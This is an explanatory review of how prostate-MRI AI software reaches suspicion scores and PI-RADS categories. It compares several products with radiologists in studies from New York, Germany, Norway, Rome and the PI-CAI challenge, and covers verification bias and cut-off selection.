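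### How the software reaches a suspicion score

The software first outlines the prostate on the T2-weighted images. It then uses the diffusion images at b = 50 and b = 1000 to calculate an ADC map and to estimate how the scan would look at b = 2000. The estimate assumes that the signal keeps falling at the same exponential rate:

S(2000) = S(1000) × e^(−1000 × ADC)

Between b = 1000 and b = 2000, the signal from tumour tissue with an ADC of 0.96 × 10⁻³ mm²/s would fall from 40 to about 15, and the signal from benign tissue with an ADC of 1.7 × 10⁻³ mm²/s would fall from 20 to about 4. The tumour would go from twice as bright as the benign tissue to about four times as bright. The calculation makes lesions stand out but adds no new information. It also evens out differences between hospitals that use different b-values, as Winkel, Wetterauer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Autonomous Detection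 and Classification of PI-RADS Lesions in an MRI Screening Population*. The Mount Sinai protocol included a measured image at b = 1600 and an ADC map based on it, so the radiologists and the software did not work from identical images.

Next, the software aligns the diffusion images with the T2-weighted ones. It can shift and rotate the diffusion images but not stretch or bend them, so it cannot correct local distortion from gas in the rectum. Winkel and colleagues, who tested an earlier version, had to exclude one of their 49 men because gas made this step fail.

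A detection network then examines the images slice by slice and marks possible lesions. Siemens trained it on lesions that expert radiologists had put in category 3 or above, so it learned what radiologists find suspicious. The software crops a block of several slices around each candidate and passes it to a filtering network, which gives the candidate a level-of-suspicion score from 1 to 100. Siemens trained this second network on lesions with biopsy results, so it learned which suspicious areas turn out to be cancer.

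The filter makes a large difference to how many men the software flags. In Winkel and colleagues' study of healthy men in a Swiss screening trial, the software with the filter flagged 87% of the men in whom radiologists had reported a category 3 to 5 lesion and cleared 50% of the others. Without the filter, it flagged 97% and cleared 16%. The percentages cleared are very rough, because they are based on only 10 of the 48 men.

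Unlike Sanford and colleagues' network, the software does not simply imitate radiologists, because it was trained with biopsy results. If a type of lesion meets the PI-RADS criteria for category 4 but usually proves benign, the filtering network may learn to give it a low score. In a comparison with radiology reports, that low score would count as a miss, even if the man had no cancer. But the filter cannot add lesions, so a cancer that the detection network misses never gets a score.

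### From suspicion score to category

The version that Winkel and colleagues tested had another network to assign the PI-RADS category. The version in New York used fixed cut-offs instead:

| Level of suspicion | Lesion diameter | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | Any | Lesion discarded, equivalent to category 1 or 2 |
| 60–79 | Any | Category 3 |
| 80–100 | Under 15 mm | Category 4 |
| 80–100 | 15 mm or more | Category 5 |

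Engel, Nedelcu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance of a fully automated AI algorithm for lesion detection*, describe the same conversion in the commercial version. They found that the suspicion score predicted biopsy results better than the category made from it (AUROC 0.850 against 0.780).

The software's conversion takes only the 15 mm cut-off from the PI-RADS rules. It ignores the zone and has no separate T2 and diffusion scores. The European Society of Urogenital Radiology's *Revisions in PI-RADS v2.1* sets out the official rules, under which a lesion smaller than 15 mm can still be a 5 if it has clearly grown beyond the prostate, but the software cannot give such a lesion a 5. It also never gives a 4 to a lesion of 15 mm or more, so a 16 mm lesion goes straight from category 3 to 5 if its suspicion score rises from 79 to 80.

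In a hypothetical case, a 17 mm nodule in the transition zone is mostly encapsulated, markedly dark on the ADC map and markedly bright on high b-value images. The filtering network gives it a suspicion score of 84.

| Feature | PI-RADS 2.1 | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Transition zone | T2-weighted images count most | No effect on the conversion |
| Mostly complete capsule | T2 score of 2 | Can affect only the suspicion score |
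| Marked diffusion changes | Diffusion score of 5, which raises the category from 2 to 3 | Can affect only the suspicion score |
| Suspicion score of 84 | Not used | Category 4 or 5 |
| Diameter of 17 mm | Already counted in the diffusion score | Category 5, not 4 |
| Result | Category 3 | Category 5 |

If this man has a PSA density of 0.08 and no family history, the European guideline recommends PSA monitoring for category 3 but a biopsy for category 5. If his suspicion score had been 75, the software would also have put him in category 3, and if it had been 55, the software would have shown no lesion.

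The word "markedly" is also harder for the software to apply. According to *Detection rates for prostate cancer using PI-RADS 2.1 upgrading rules*, it means that the signal change in such a nodule is stronger than anywhere else in the same zone. A radiologist can check the whole zone, but the filtering network receives only the block around the candidate.

### Agreement with the reports

The radiologists had reported 274 lesions in categories 3 to 5, and the software marked 285. Of the software's marks, 143 were in the same place as a reported lesion, so it found 52% of the reported lesions, and about half of its marks matched nothing in the reports.

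The table shows how well the software agreed with the reports at three cut-offs. Three radiology trainees also scored a subset of 98 scans. Sensitivity and specificity here measure agreement with the radiologist, not detection of cancer.

| Positive if | Software's sensitivity | Software's specificity | Software's kappa (95% interval) | Trainees' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 3 or above | 56% | 71% | 0.26 (0.18–0.35) | 0.66 |
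| Category 4 or above | 65% | 81% | 0.46 (0.37–0.55) | 0.53 |
| Category 5 | 82% | 94% | 0.68 (0.59–0.78) | 0.71 |

With only 98 scans, the trainees' kappas could easily be off by 0.15 or more. The software and the trainees may therefore have agreed with the reports about equally well when only categories 4 and 5 counted as positive. When category 3 also counted, the trainees agreed with the reports much better than the software did.

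Part of that gap may arise because Jain and colleagues counted a man as a match only if the software and the radiologist had marked a lesion in the same place. The software marked at least one lesion in 205 men, but the patient-level results include only 186 positives (120 matches and 66 false alarms). In the other 19 men, the software and the radiologist had apparently marked different places, and Jain and colleagues counted these men as misses. Counting them as agreements would raise the kappa from 0.26 to about 0.35. The strict rule suits targeted biopsy, where a misplaced mark misdirects the needle. But Jain and colleagues do not say whether they applied it to the trainees, whose task would have been easier without it.

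The software scored 85 lesions as category 3 and the radiologists scored 92, but these were mostly different lesions. The published counts imply that the software found only 27 of the radiologists' 92 category 3 lesions, compared with 116 of their 182 lesions in categories 4 and 5. It scored at least 12 of those 27 higher than the radiologists had, so both gave a 3 to at most 15 lesions. The earlier version that Winkel and colleagues tested also found a smaller share of category 3 lesions (12 of 28) than of lesions in category 4 (16 of 22) or category 5 (5 of 5).

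The software's 52% is a little below the 57% agreement between radiologists in Greer and colleagues' study on which lesions to mark, but the two studies covered different kinds of patients and matched lesions differently.

*Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (Ferreira, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.388 between a rival product, mdprostate, and routine reports on 959 Norwegian men. This kappa measures agreement on the PI-RADS category rather than on a single cut-off, and 86.5% of the men had significant cancer, so it does not show which product agrees better with radiologists.

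Jain and colleagues suggest that the software's high negative predictive values could help men avoid unnecessary biopsies. Radiologists had reported a category 4 or 5 in 50 (17%) of the 292 men the software put below category 4. That is about half the 33% rate among all the men in the study, but still too high to rule out a suspicious lesion. The negative predictive value for category 5 was 97%, but a tool that never reported a 5 would have reached 87%, because only 56 of the 442 men had one. These figures don't measure a man's risk of cancer, because the study did not use biopsy results.

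### Where the software and radiologists disagreed

An expert radiologist and the MRI fellow reviewed the disagreements over category 3 and above. In 33 of the 66 men with false alarms, they thought the software had marked benign enlargement, scarring or the effects of inflammation. In another 22, it had marked the verumontanum, part of the central zone or lesions they considered category 2. The verumontanum is a small mound in the wall of the urethra where the ejaculatory ducts open. The central zone is a cone of normal tissue around those ducts, near the bladder. The paper does not explain the false alarms in the other 11 men.

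Most of these also mislead people. *Prostate Cancer and Its Mimics* (Żurowska, Pęksa and colleagues, 2023) describes the tissues that radiologists most often mistake for cancer and the signs that help distinguish them from it.

| Tissue | Why it can look like cancer | What helps a radiologist | False alarms reported in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign nodules | Some are dark on T2-weighted images and restrict diffusion | Round shape and complete capsule | Yes |
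| Inflamed tissue | Dark, with restricted diffusion | Diffuse or linear shape, and the man's symptoms | Yes |
| Central zone | Dark on T2-weighted images and sometimes on the ADC map | Matching shape on both sides, seen best from the front | Yes |
| Fibrous and muscular tissue at the front of the gland | Very dark on T2-weighted images | Not bright at high b | No |
| Veins beside the gland | Sometimes dark on T2-weighted images and mildly bright on diffusion images | Continuing into other vessels | No |
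| Bleeding after a biopsy | Can be dark and restrict diffusion | Often bright on T1-weighted images | No |

Some of these signs depend on T1-weighted images, contrast images or medical history, which the software does not receive. A radiologist can also recognise the central zone by its symmetry. The review *False positive and false negative diagnoses of prostate cancer* describes it as an even, dark band visible in up to four in five men. If the block around a candidate contains only one side of this band, the filtering network cannot compare the two sides.

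Some errors are unavoidable even with all this information. Żurowska and colleagues note that focal inflammation can look exactly like a category 4 or 5 cancer, and that only a biopsy can tell the two apart. The New York reviewers had no biopsy results, so their explanations for the false alarms are judgements based on the images.

The software missed a reported lesion in 96 men. The reviewers placed 16 of these lesions near the boundary between the peripheral and transition zones, 7 at the outer edge of the gland and 4 at the apex, its lower tip, which together make up just over a quarter of the misses. The paper does not report how many lesions the software found in the same places, so these counts do not show that it did worse there. The software's success rate did not differ significantly between the peripheral and transition zones as a whole.

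Lesion size was the only significant predictor of a match between the software and the report. The main lesion averaged 1.6 cm when they matched and 1.0 cm when they did not. Each extra centimetre multiplied the odds of a match by 3.7, so if the software had an even chance of matching the report on a 1 cm lesion, it would match on a 2 cm lesion about 79% of the time. Jain and colleagues suggest that small lesions are harder because thick image slices blend them with the surrounding tissue, and because a slight misalignment can put a lesion in different positions on the T2-weighted and diffusion images.

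Image quality had no significant effect, but more than 90% of the images were good or excellent, so the study was unlikely to detect one. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of the software in Shanghai on 354 men who had biopsies (*Automated deep-learning system in the assessment of MRI-visible prostate cancer*). Image distortion next to the rectum multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 5.5 and the odds of a missed cancer by 3.3. The software also tended to miss small cancers and raise false alarms about large benign lesions.

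Hu and colleagues then gave the software diffusion images from a technique that scans a smaller area and produces less distortion. With these images, the software found 93% of the cancers instead of 73%, but its specificity for lesions fell from 76% to 61%. Changing how a hospital takes diffusion images may therefore change how readily the software reports a lesion.

### The same software at three German hospitals

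The main weakness of the New York study is its reference standard, the radiologist's report, because a finding counted as a false alarm may be a cancer the radiologist missed. Jain and colleagues chose this reference because a study limited to men with biopsies would include too many cancers to represent everyday practice. They also argue that the trainees' agreement with the reports supports this choice, but trainees often learn to score from specialists and may share their mistakes.

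Oerther, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Center Benchmarking of a Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, tested version 1.3.3 on 91 men in Freiburg, Tübingen and Ulm. All the men had targeted and systematic biopsies, and 63 had significant cancer. The same two Siemens employees are co-authors.

| Measured against biopsy | Radiologists' sensitivity | Software's sensitivity | Radiologists' specificity | Software's specificity |
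|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, category 3 or above | 98% | 97% | 29% | 54% |
| Men, category 4 or above | 92% | 91% | 64% | 57% |
| Lesions, category 3 or above | 97% | 86% | 20% | 70% |
| Lesions, category 4 or above | 90% | 81% | 70% | 78% |

The software did not detect 52 of the 138 lesions that the radiologists had described. Biopsy found significant cancer in 11 of these 52, all grade group 3 or 4, so these were serious misses. The other 41 contained no significant cancer, but the radiologists had scored at least 29 of them as category 3 or above. A comparison with radiology reports, like the one in New York, would have counted each of those 29 as an error by the software.

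Some of the lesions that the software failed to match in New York were therefore probably benign too. The German results do not show how many, because the two groups of men were very different, nor do they show how many of the New York false alarms were cancers. In Germany, the software marked an average of 0.38 extra lesions per man, which Oerther and colleagues could not check against targeted biopsies. The lesion-level specificity of 70% excludes these extra lesions, so it probably overstates the software's performance.

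The software missed far fewer men with cancer than individual cancers, because many men had more than one lesion and finding one was enough. It found nothing suspicious in 17 men, two of whom had significant cancer. Oerther and colleagues suggest that, with further development and testing, such software could rule out cancer before a radiologist reads the scan. However, the negative predictive value of 88% is based on only those 17 men, and its 95% interval runs from 64% to 99%.

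The specificities for men are also uncertain, because only 28 of the 91 had no significant cancer. With category 3 and above as positive, the software correctly classified 15 of the 28 as negative and the radiologists 8. Raising the cut-off to category 4 increased these numbers to 16 and 18. The radiologists' number rose more because they had put ten men without significant cancer in category 3. The software had put only five men in that category, and four of them had significant cancer. Five men are too few to establish the risk of significant cancer in the software's category 3, but the result is a reason not to assume the one-in-five risk that doctors associate with a radiologist's category 3.

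The software's measurements could also affect biopsy decisions. It tended to draw larger outlines around lesions, with a median volume of 1.13 mL, compared with 0.77 mL for the outlines prepared for biopsy. Spheres of these volumes would be about 13 and 11 mm in diameter. The difference was not statistically significant, but a bias of this kind would move some lesions from category 4 to 5.

The classifier also gave significantly smaller prostate volumes than the radiology reports, with a median of 45 mL against 52 mL. For a man in PI-RADS category 3 with a PSA of 5 ng/mL, the smaller volume raises the PSA density from 0.096 to 0.11, past the European guideline's 0.10 cut-off.

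## Automated and human scores checked against biopsy

When software and a radiologist give the same man different scores, a biopsy can usually show which score was more accurate. Engel and colleagues had biopsy results for 272 men who had an MRI in Freiburg between 2017 and 2020. Of these men, 135 had clinically significant cancer. Urologists took an average of 34 cores from each man, some aimed at suspicious lesions and the rest spread across the gland, so they probably missed few significant cancers. Residents wrote the MRI reports in routine practice, supervised by radiologists with varying experience of prostate imaging.

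The software was the commercial Siemens product, which assigns a PI-RADS category based on a suspicion score and the lesion's diameter. Two of the study's co-authors are Siemens employees. Oerther and colleagues also included patients from Freiburg in overlapping years, so some men may be in both studies.

### Cancer rates in each category

| Category | Software: men with significant cancer | Radiologists: men with significant cancer |
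|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 8 of 71 (11%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| 3 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| 4 | 29 of 54 (54%) | 61 of 149 (41%) |
| 5 | 92 of 125 (74%) | 68 of 74 (92%) |

The software's rates rise with each category, as they should. The radiologists' rate falls between categories 1–2 and category 3, but the 18% is only two of eleven men, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 52%. When Engel and colleagues counted lesions instead of men, the radiologists' rates rose throughout (4%, 7%, 29% and 82%), while the software's dipped at category 3 (12%, 7%, 47% and 68%). It is therefore uncertain for both whether the rate is higher in category 3 than in categories 1–2.

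The difference in category 5 is the only one in the table that was statistically significant. Of the 74 men the radiologists scored 5, six had no clinically significant cancer, compared with 33 of the 125 men the software scored 5. Both gave a 5 to the same 67 men. The published counts imply that 25 to 31 of the 58 men who got a 5 only from the software had clinically significant cancer. That is 43% to 53%, about the risk doctors expect from a score of 4.

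Radiologists had scored 49 of those 58 men as 4, and size alone separates most 4s from 5s, so overestimates of lesion size may partly explain the excess of 5s. The same software tended to draw larger outlines than radiologists in Oerther and colleagues' study. In *Artificial Intelligence in Prostate MRI*, a study from Rome, Castellana, Marzi and colleagues (2026) found that a rival product, PAROS, also measured lesions an average of 3 mm larger than a radiologist did. Engel and colleagues write that their own data cannot explain the excess.

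### Who was right when they disagreed

| | Radiologists | Software |
|---|---|---|
| **Category 3 or above counts as positive** | | |
| Sensitivity | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| Specificity | 6.6% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 52.2% | 70.0% |
| **Category 4 or above counts as positive** | | |
| Sensitivity | 95.6% | 89.6% |
| Specificity | 31.4% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 73.5% |

Accuracy here is the share of all men the reader classified correctly. Half the men had significant cancer, so calling every scan positive would have been 50% accurate, almost as high as the radiologists' 52.2%.

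When category 3 or above counted as positive, the software and the radiologists disagreed about 80 men. The radiologists alone flagged 70 of them, of whom 8 had significant cancer and 62 did not (13 of the 62 had a grade group 1 tumour). The software alone flagged the other 10, of whom 2 had significant cancer. The software was therefore right about 64 of the 80 men and the radiologists about 16.

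Engel and colleagues report that the software missed eight cancers, or 3%, but that is a percentage of all 261 men whom the radiologists had flagged. Only 133 of those men had significant cancer, so the software missed 6% of the cancers. In four of the eight men, only the systematic cores contained significant cancer, not the targeted ones. The radiologists were right to suspect cancer in those four men but may have marked the wrong spot.

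Some of the difference in accuracy comes from the radiologists' lower threshold for suspicion. A fairer comparison uses cut-offs that find about the same number of cancers. The radiologists' categories 4 and 5 included 129 of the 135 men with significant cancer, and the software's categories 3 to 5 included 127. At those cut-offs, the radiologists cleared 43 of the 137 men without significant cancer and the software cleared 63. The software was better at clearing men without significant cancer, and the radiologists were better at identifying men who almost certainly had it. These strengths roughly offset each other, so the AUROCs were similar, at 0.786 for the radiologists and 0.780 for the software's categories.

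The paper illustrates a serious error of each kind. A 77-year-old man with a PSA of 10.9 ng/mL had a lesion at the back of the left peripheral zone. The radiologists scored it 4, but the software marked nothing. Two of three targeted cores and four of 22 systematic cores contained Gleason 4+3 cancer (grade group 3).

In the opposite case, a 66-year-old man with a PSA of 6.3 ng/mL had a lesion at the front of the right transition zone. The radiologists scored it 2 and the software 4. All three targeted cores contained significant cancer, one of them with a Gleason score of 4+4 (grade group 4). The 23 systematic cores showed only a grade group 1 tumour, so without the targeted cores his doctors would have believed he had a low-risk cancer.

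### Verification bias

Radiologists usually clear far more than 6.6% of men without significant cancer. Engel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found 43% at the same cut-off, and suggest that the residents and their supervisors scored doubtful lesions high to be safe. The figure is also low because the study included only men who had a biopsy, and men with a low MRI score often don't have one. Most of the men whom the radiologists had correctly cleared were therefore missing from the study.

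Verification bias arises when a test's result influences who gets the reference test. It makes the first test look more sensitive than it is, because the cancers that test misses tend to stay undiscovered. It also makes the test look less specific than it is, because few of its correct negatives are counted.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 hypothetical patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of these have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of these have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, sensitivity is 50/55 (91%) and specificity is 35/60 (58%).

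The standard correction assumes that unbiopsied patients have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. That gives 67 cancers among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. The sensitivity falls to 67/117, or 57%, and the specificity rises to 350/383, or 91%. The correction is unstable when biopsies find few cancers in patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, and 87% if they had found one.

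Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, corrected for this bias in a British screening study of 403 men. The specificity of MRI was 51% among the 166 men who had a biopsy and about 79% after correction. Sensitivity hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the original estimate was accurate, because only one of the 221 men with negative results on all three of the study's screening tests had a biopsy, and his result had to represent the other 220.

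*CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a study at University College London Hospitals, includes a related correction that gives more weight to biopsied men from groups that rarely have a biopsy. For example, if one in ten low-scoring men has a biopsy, each man biopsied counts as ten.

Verification bias can also make software look better than an equally good radiologist. Suppose 1,000 men have an MRI and 300 of them have significant cancer. The radiologist and the software each flag 90% of the men with cancer and clear 70% of the others, and their errors are independent. Doctors biopsy only the men the radiologist flagged, 270 with cancer and 210 without.

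| | Radiologist | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity among biopsied men | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity among biopsied men | 0% | 70% |
| Accuracy among biopsied men | 56% | 81% |
| Accuracy among all 1,000 men | 76% | 76% |

The Freiburg results show a milder version of this pattern. In practice, the same scans often mislead both the radiologists and the software, which would reduce the software's apparent advantage in specificity. But in Freiburg the software could still gain specificity by rejecting the radiologists' false alarms. Any false alarms of its own in men the radiologists had cleared lowered its specificity little, because the study included few of those men. In New York, where men could be included without a biopsy, the software raised 66 such alarms among 442 men.

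The Freiburg result shows what might happen if a hospital used the software as a second check on men whom a radiologist had already flagged. Following the software would have spared 62 correctly cleared men a biopsy, but left eight significant cancers undiagnosed, at least for a time. The result does not show how the software would perform in place of the radiologist.

One partial remedy is to biopsy lesions that only the software marks. Harmon, Tetreault and colleagues (2025), in *Research-based clinical deployment of artificial intelligence algorithm for prostate MRI*, did this with 35 men at the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist read each scan, then reviewed the software's marks and accepted or rejected them as biopsy targets.

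| Who marked the lesion | Significant cancer |
|---|---|
| Both | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Software only, accepted by the radiologist | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| Radiologist only | 4 of 21 (19%) |

In one man, the only significant cancer was in a lesion that the radiologist had at first overlooked. The software's rate might have been lower if the radiologist had not been able to reject its marks, and the results still exclude men whom doctors did not send for biopsy. Castellana and colleagues' results in Rome also suggest that significant cancer is more likely when the software and the radiologist agree on a high score. When PAROS and a radiologist with 25 years' experience both gave a 4 or 5, 87 of 104 men had significant cancer. When the radiologist gave a 4 or 5 and PAROS gave a 3, two of nine men did, and in the reverse case four of ten did. The two groups with differing scores are too small to show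 whether PAROS or the radiologist was more accurate.

### Software that rarely uses category 3

Ferreira and colleagues found a kappa of 0.388 between mdprostate and routine reports at Akershus University Hospital in Norway. The radiologists put 13.0% of the 959 men in category 3, the middle of the scale, while the software put 3.5% there.

| Category | Radiologists: men | With significant cancer | Software: men | With significant cancer |
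|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 60 | 55% | 120 | 60% |
| 3 | 125 | 68% | 34 | 79% |
| 4 | 232 | 84% | 165 | 78% |
| 5 | 542 | 96% | 640 | 94% |

These cancer rates are far higher than most hospitals would see. Only 17 of the 129 men without significant cancer had no cancer at all, so specificity in this study mostly measures how often a reader gave a low score to a man with a grade group 1 tumour.

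| Positive if | Radiologists' sensitivity | Software's sensitivity | Radiologists' specificity | Software's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 3 or above | 96.0% | 91.3% | 20.9% | 37.2% |
| Category 4 or above | 85.8% | 88.1% | 51.9% | 42.6% |

When software rarely gives a PI-RADS score of 3, fewer men have a next step that depends on PSA density and family history, which saves time and spares some of them uncertainty. But some scans are still ambiguous, and the software has to score them above or below 3.

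In Norway, the software gave a PI-RADS score of 1 or 2 to twice as many men as the radiologists did. As a result, it missed 72 significant cancers, while the radiologists missed 33. Of these missed cancers, 24 of the software's and 7 of the radiologists' were grade group 3 or higher. But the software also flagged 21 fewer men without significant cancer than the radiologists did.

How poor that exchange looks depends on how common significant cancer is. If 300 of 1,000 men had significant cancer and the percentages stayed the same, the software would miss about 14 more of these cancers than the radiologists and flag about 114 fewer men without significant cancer. But the specificities might well change if most men without significant cancer had no cancer at all.

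The software assigns category 3 less often than the radiologists do, which also gives a hospital less choice of cut-off. If a hospital stopped counting the radiologists' category 3 as positive, it would clear 40 more of the Norwegian men without significant cancer and miss 85 more cancers. The same change to the software's cut-off would clear 7 more men and miss 27 more cancers.

Among 391 men who later had their prostates removed, the radiologists had given a score of 1 or 2 to 16 men and the software to 33, including 10 who got such a score from both. The software therefore missed about twice as many cancers as the radiologists. Ferreira and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.83 and conclude that the software was nearly four times as likely to miss a cancer, but that ratio compares only the 23 men whose cancer only the software missed with the 6 whose cancer only the radiologists missed.

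The reference standard also differed between men with positive and negative MRIs. Men with a negative MRI had a biopsy only if a rectal examination or PSA density still suggested cancer, and those biopsies included no targeted cores. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of bias in such studies, giving positive cases a better reference test than negative ones inflates both sensitivity and specificity. mdprostate also could not produce a valid result for 14 scans, so a hospital would still need a radiologist to read such cases.

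### Continuous scores and fixed categories

A hospital could use the Siemens software's continuous level-of-suspicion score instead of its category. Bayerl, Appel and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of AI-powered prostate MRI against biopsy ground truth*, compared the two outputs on 122 examinations in Erlangen, 57 of them in men with significant cancer. The AUROC was 0.833 for the category and 0.882 for the continuous score (p = 0.106). Two of the authors work for Siemens.

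Dividing a continuous score into categories hides differences within each category. Suppose a man with cancer scores 98, a man without it scores 82, and both have 10 mm lesions. The continuous score ranks them correctly, but both are category 4, so the pair counts as a tie in the AUROC. If the second man's lesion measures 16 mm instead, he moves to category 5 and is ranked above the man with cancer.

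Chance could plausibly explain the difference in Erlangen. The 95% interval runs from 0.010 in favour of the categories to 0.108 in favour of the continuous score, so the study was too small to settle the question. In Freiburg, with more than twice as many patients, Engel and colleagues found a significant difference in the same direction. The continuous score there also had a significantly higher AUROC than the radiologists' categories (0.850 against 0.786). Together, the two studies make it likely that converting the score to categories loses useful information.

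Bayerl and colleagues then looked for the cut-off on the continuous score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. It was 81, just above the software's boundary of 80 for category 4. Raising the cut-off from 80 to 81 increased specificity from 63.1% to 70.8% and left sensitivity unchanged at 94.7%.

The whole improvement came from five examinations that scored exactly 80, all of men without significant cancer. One was apparently of a 73-year-old man with a partly encapsulated nodule in the transition zone. The nodule would have scored 3 under the PI-RADS rules, but the software gave it a 4, and biopsy found a grade group 1 tumour. If each cut-off were equally likely to be right in each examination, all five would favour the same one about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). Five disagreements were therefore too few to reach the usual 5% level of significance, however they were split.

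A cut-off chosen this way tends to look better than it is, because researchers select and test it on the same patients. It performs best in that sample partly by chance. In another hospital, some men with a score of 80 might have cancer, and a cut-off of 81 would miss them.

Bayerl and colleagues estimated this optimism by bootstrapping. They drew 2,000 random samples from their own data, allowing the same examination to appear more than once, and found the best cut-off in each. They then measured how much worse each cut-off performed on the original data than on the sample that had produced it. Correcting for the average drop lowered the sensitivity to 92.9% and the specificity to 69.1%. The best cut-off ranged from 75.5 to 86.5 in the middle 95% of samples. Because every sample was drawn from the Erlangen patients, bootstrapping cannot show how the cut-off would perform with other scanners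 or a different mix of men.

A hospital would have to check the continuous score against its own biopsy results before using it to estimate risk, because a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of cancer. The software also discards lesions that score below 60, so a hospital that wanted to miss fewer cancers could not set its cut-off below 60. In Erlangen, the software showed no lesion in 31 examinations, including those of two men with significant cancer.

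## The PI-CAI comparison with 62 radiologists and tests at other hospitals

The studies in Freiburg, Norway and Erlangen each compared one product with biopsy results from a single hospital. PI-CAI (Prostate Imaging: Cancer AI) was much larger. For *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (2024), Saha, Bosma and colleagues collected 10,207 MRI examinations of 9,129 men from three centres in the Netherlands and one in Norway. They used 9,207 of the Dutch examinations to develop an AI system and 1,000 from all four centres to test it. None of the men had a previous diagnosis of clinically significant cancer, and about 24% of the examinations were of men who turned out to have it.

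### Five algorithms combined

The organisers found their algorithms through a public competition. According to UroToday's *PI-CAI Challenge* (2024), 809 people from 53 countries signed up in 2022, and teams submitted 293 algorithms. Teams could download about 1,500 scans for training, but the organisers kept the test scans hidden. The organisers then retrained the five best algorithms, from teams in Australia, China, France, Turkey and the United States, on 9,107 scans and averaged their outputs. They appear to have ranked the entries on the same 1,000 scans they used for the final test. Some winners will have done well on those scans partly by luck, so the final result may slightly overstate how well the combined algorithms perform.

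The system uses biparametric scans and the man's age, PSA and prostate volume. It gives each suspicious lesion, and the man as a whole, a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of clinically significant cancer. It does not assign a PI-RADS category, so a lesion measured at 15 mm instead of 14 mm does not jump to a higher one. Its developers trained it to detect cancer, not to predict a radiologist's score, so it does not learn one reader's habit of putting many men in category 3. Radiologists still influenced the training data because their reports largely determined which men had a biopsy.

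A risk score is harder to act on than a PI-RADS category, because European guidelines cover what to do with a category 3 but not with a score of 45. Doctors could not simply add the usual PSA density rule, because the score already takes PSA and prostate volume into account.

### Radiologists in the study and in routine practice

Saha and colleagues compared the system with two groups of radiologists. One group was 62 volunteers from 45 centres in 20 countries, who read 400 of the test scans for the study. The other was the radiologists who had written the original reports on all 1,000 test scans. In both comparisons, the team counted category 3 or above as positive and set the system's cut-off to match the radiologists' sensitivity.

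| Compared with | Sensitivity of both | Radiologists' specificity | AI's specificity | AI's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 study readers, 400 scans | 89.4% | 57.7% | about 79% | 0.91 |
| Original reports, 1,000 scans | 96.1% | 69.0% | 68.9% | 0.93 |

The system had an AUROC of 0.91, significantly higher than the study readers' average of 0.86. Of the 400 men, 133 had clinically significant cancer and 267 did not. At equal sensitivity, the system raised about 56 false alarms, compared with an average of about 113 for the readers, and flagged 20% fewer men with grade group 1 cancer. At equal specificity, it found eight or nine more clinically significant cancers.

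The readers had a median of seven years' experience with prostate MRI, and 74% met the European criteria for experts, which require more than 1,000 prostate scans in total and more than 200 a year. Each reader scored about 100 scans, first without contrast images and then with them. The comparison used the second set of scores, so the readers had more images than the AI. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, report that the contrast images raised the readers' AUROC only from 0.853 to 0.859 and left the man's category unchanged in 91% of readings.

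A low threshold for suspicion explains some of the readers' false alarms, but not the whole difference between the readers and the AI system. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025), the protocol for a follow-up study, reanalyses the same readings with only categories 4 and 5 counted as positive. The readers then found 85% of the cancers and cleared 72% of the other men, while the AI system found 89% and cleared 79%.

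The same protocol shows that pairs of readers agreed on whether a scan belonged in category 3 or above 73% of the time, and on whether it belonged in category 4 or above 78% of the time. Combined with the readers' rates of positive scores, these figures imply Fleiss' kappas of about 0.45 and 0.56. For category 3 or above, agreement was 89% among men with significant cancer and 66% among men without it.

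Part of the system's advantage may come from averaging. Its score combines five algorithms, so the other four can outweigh one algorithm's mistake, while each radiologist worked alone. The average of five radiologists' scores would probably also be more accurate than a typical radiologist's. Twilt and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.869 for the expert readers and 0.833 for the others, a smaller difference than the one between the readers and the system. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer* later tested the same system as an aid to 61 readers.

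### Why the original reports were harder to match

The system's specificity was 0.1 percentage points lower than that of the original reports. In a UroToday interview, *PI-CAI Study Evaluates AI for Detecting Prostate Cancer on MRI* (2025), Saha described this difference as a single extra false positive. The system failed the study's test of non-inferiority, meaning a test of whether it was at least not much worse, because PI-CAI also required its specificity to be higher than that of the reports. It met the other requirement, as the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference was −4 points, within the permitted −5. Many studies would have required only this, so some later accounts call the system non-inferior to routine practice, although the paper states that non-inferiority was not confirmed.

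The system performed about equally well in both comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.93, but the radiologists' results differed much more. The original reports had higher sensitivity and specificity than the study readers. Easier scans probably don't explain this difference, because the 400 scans were a random sample of the 1,000.

Saha's explanation is that radiologists in routine practice knew the patient's history and could ask colleagues about difficult scans. They also knew their own hospital's scanners, while the study readers read images from other hospitals in an online viewer.

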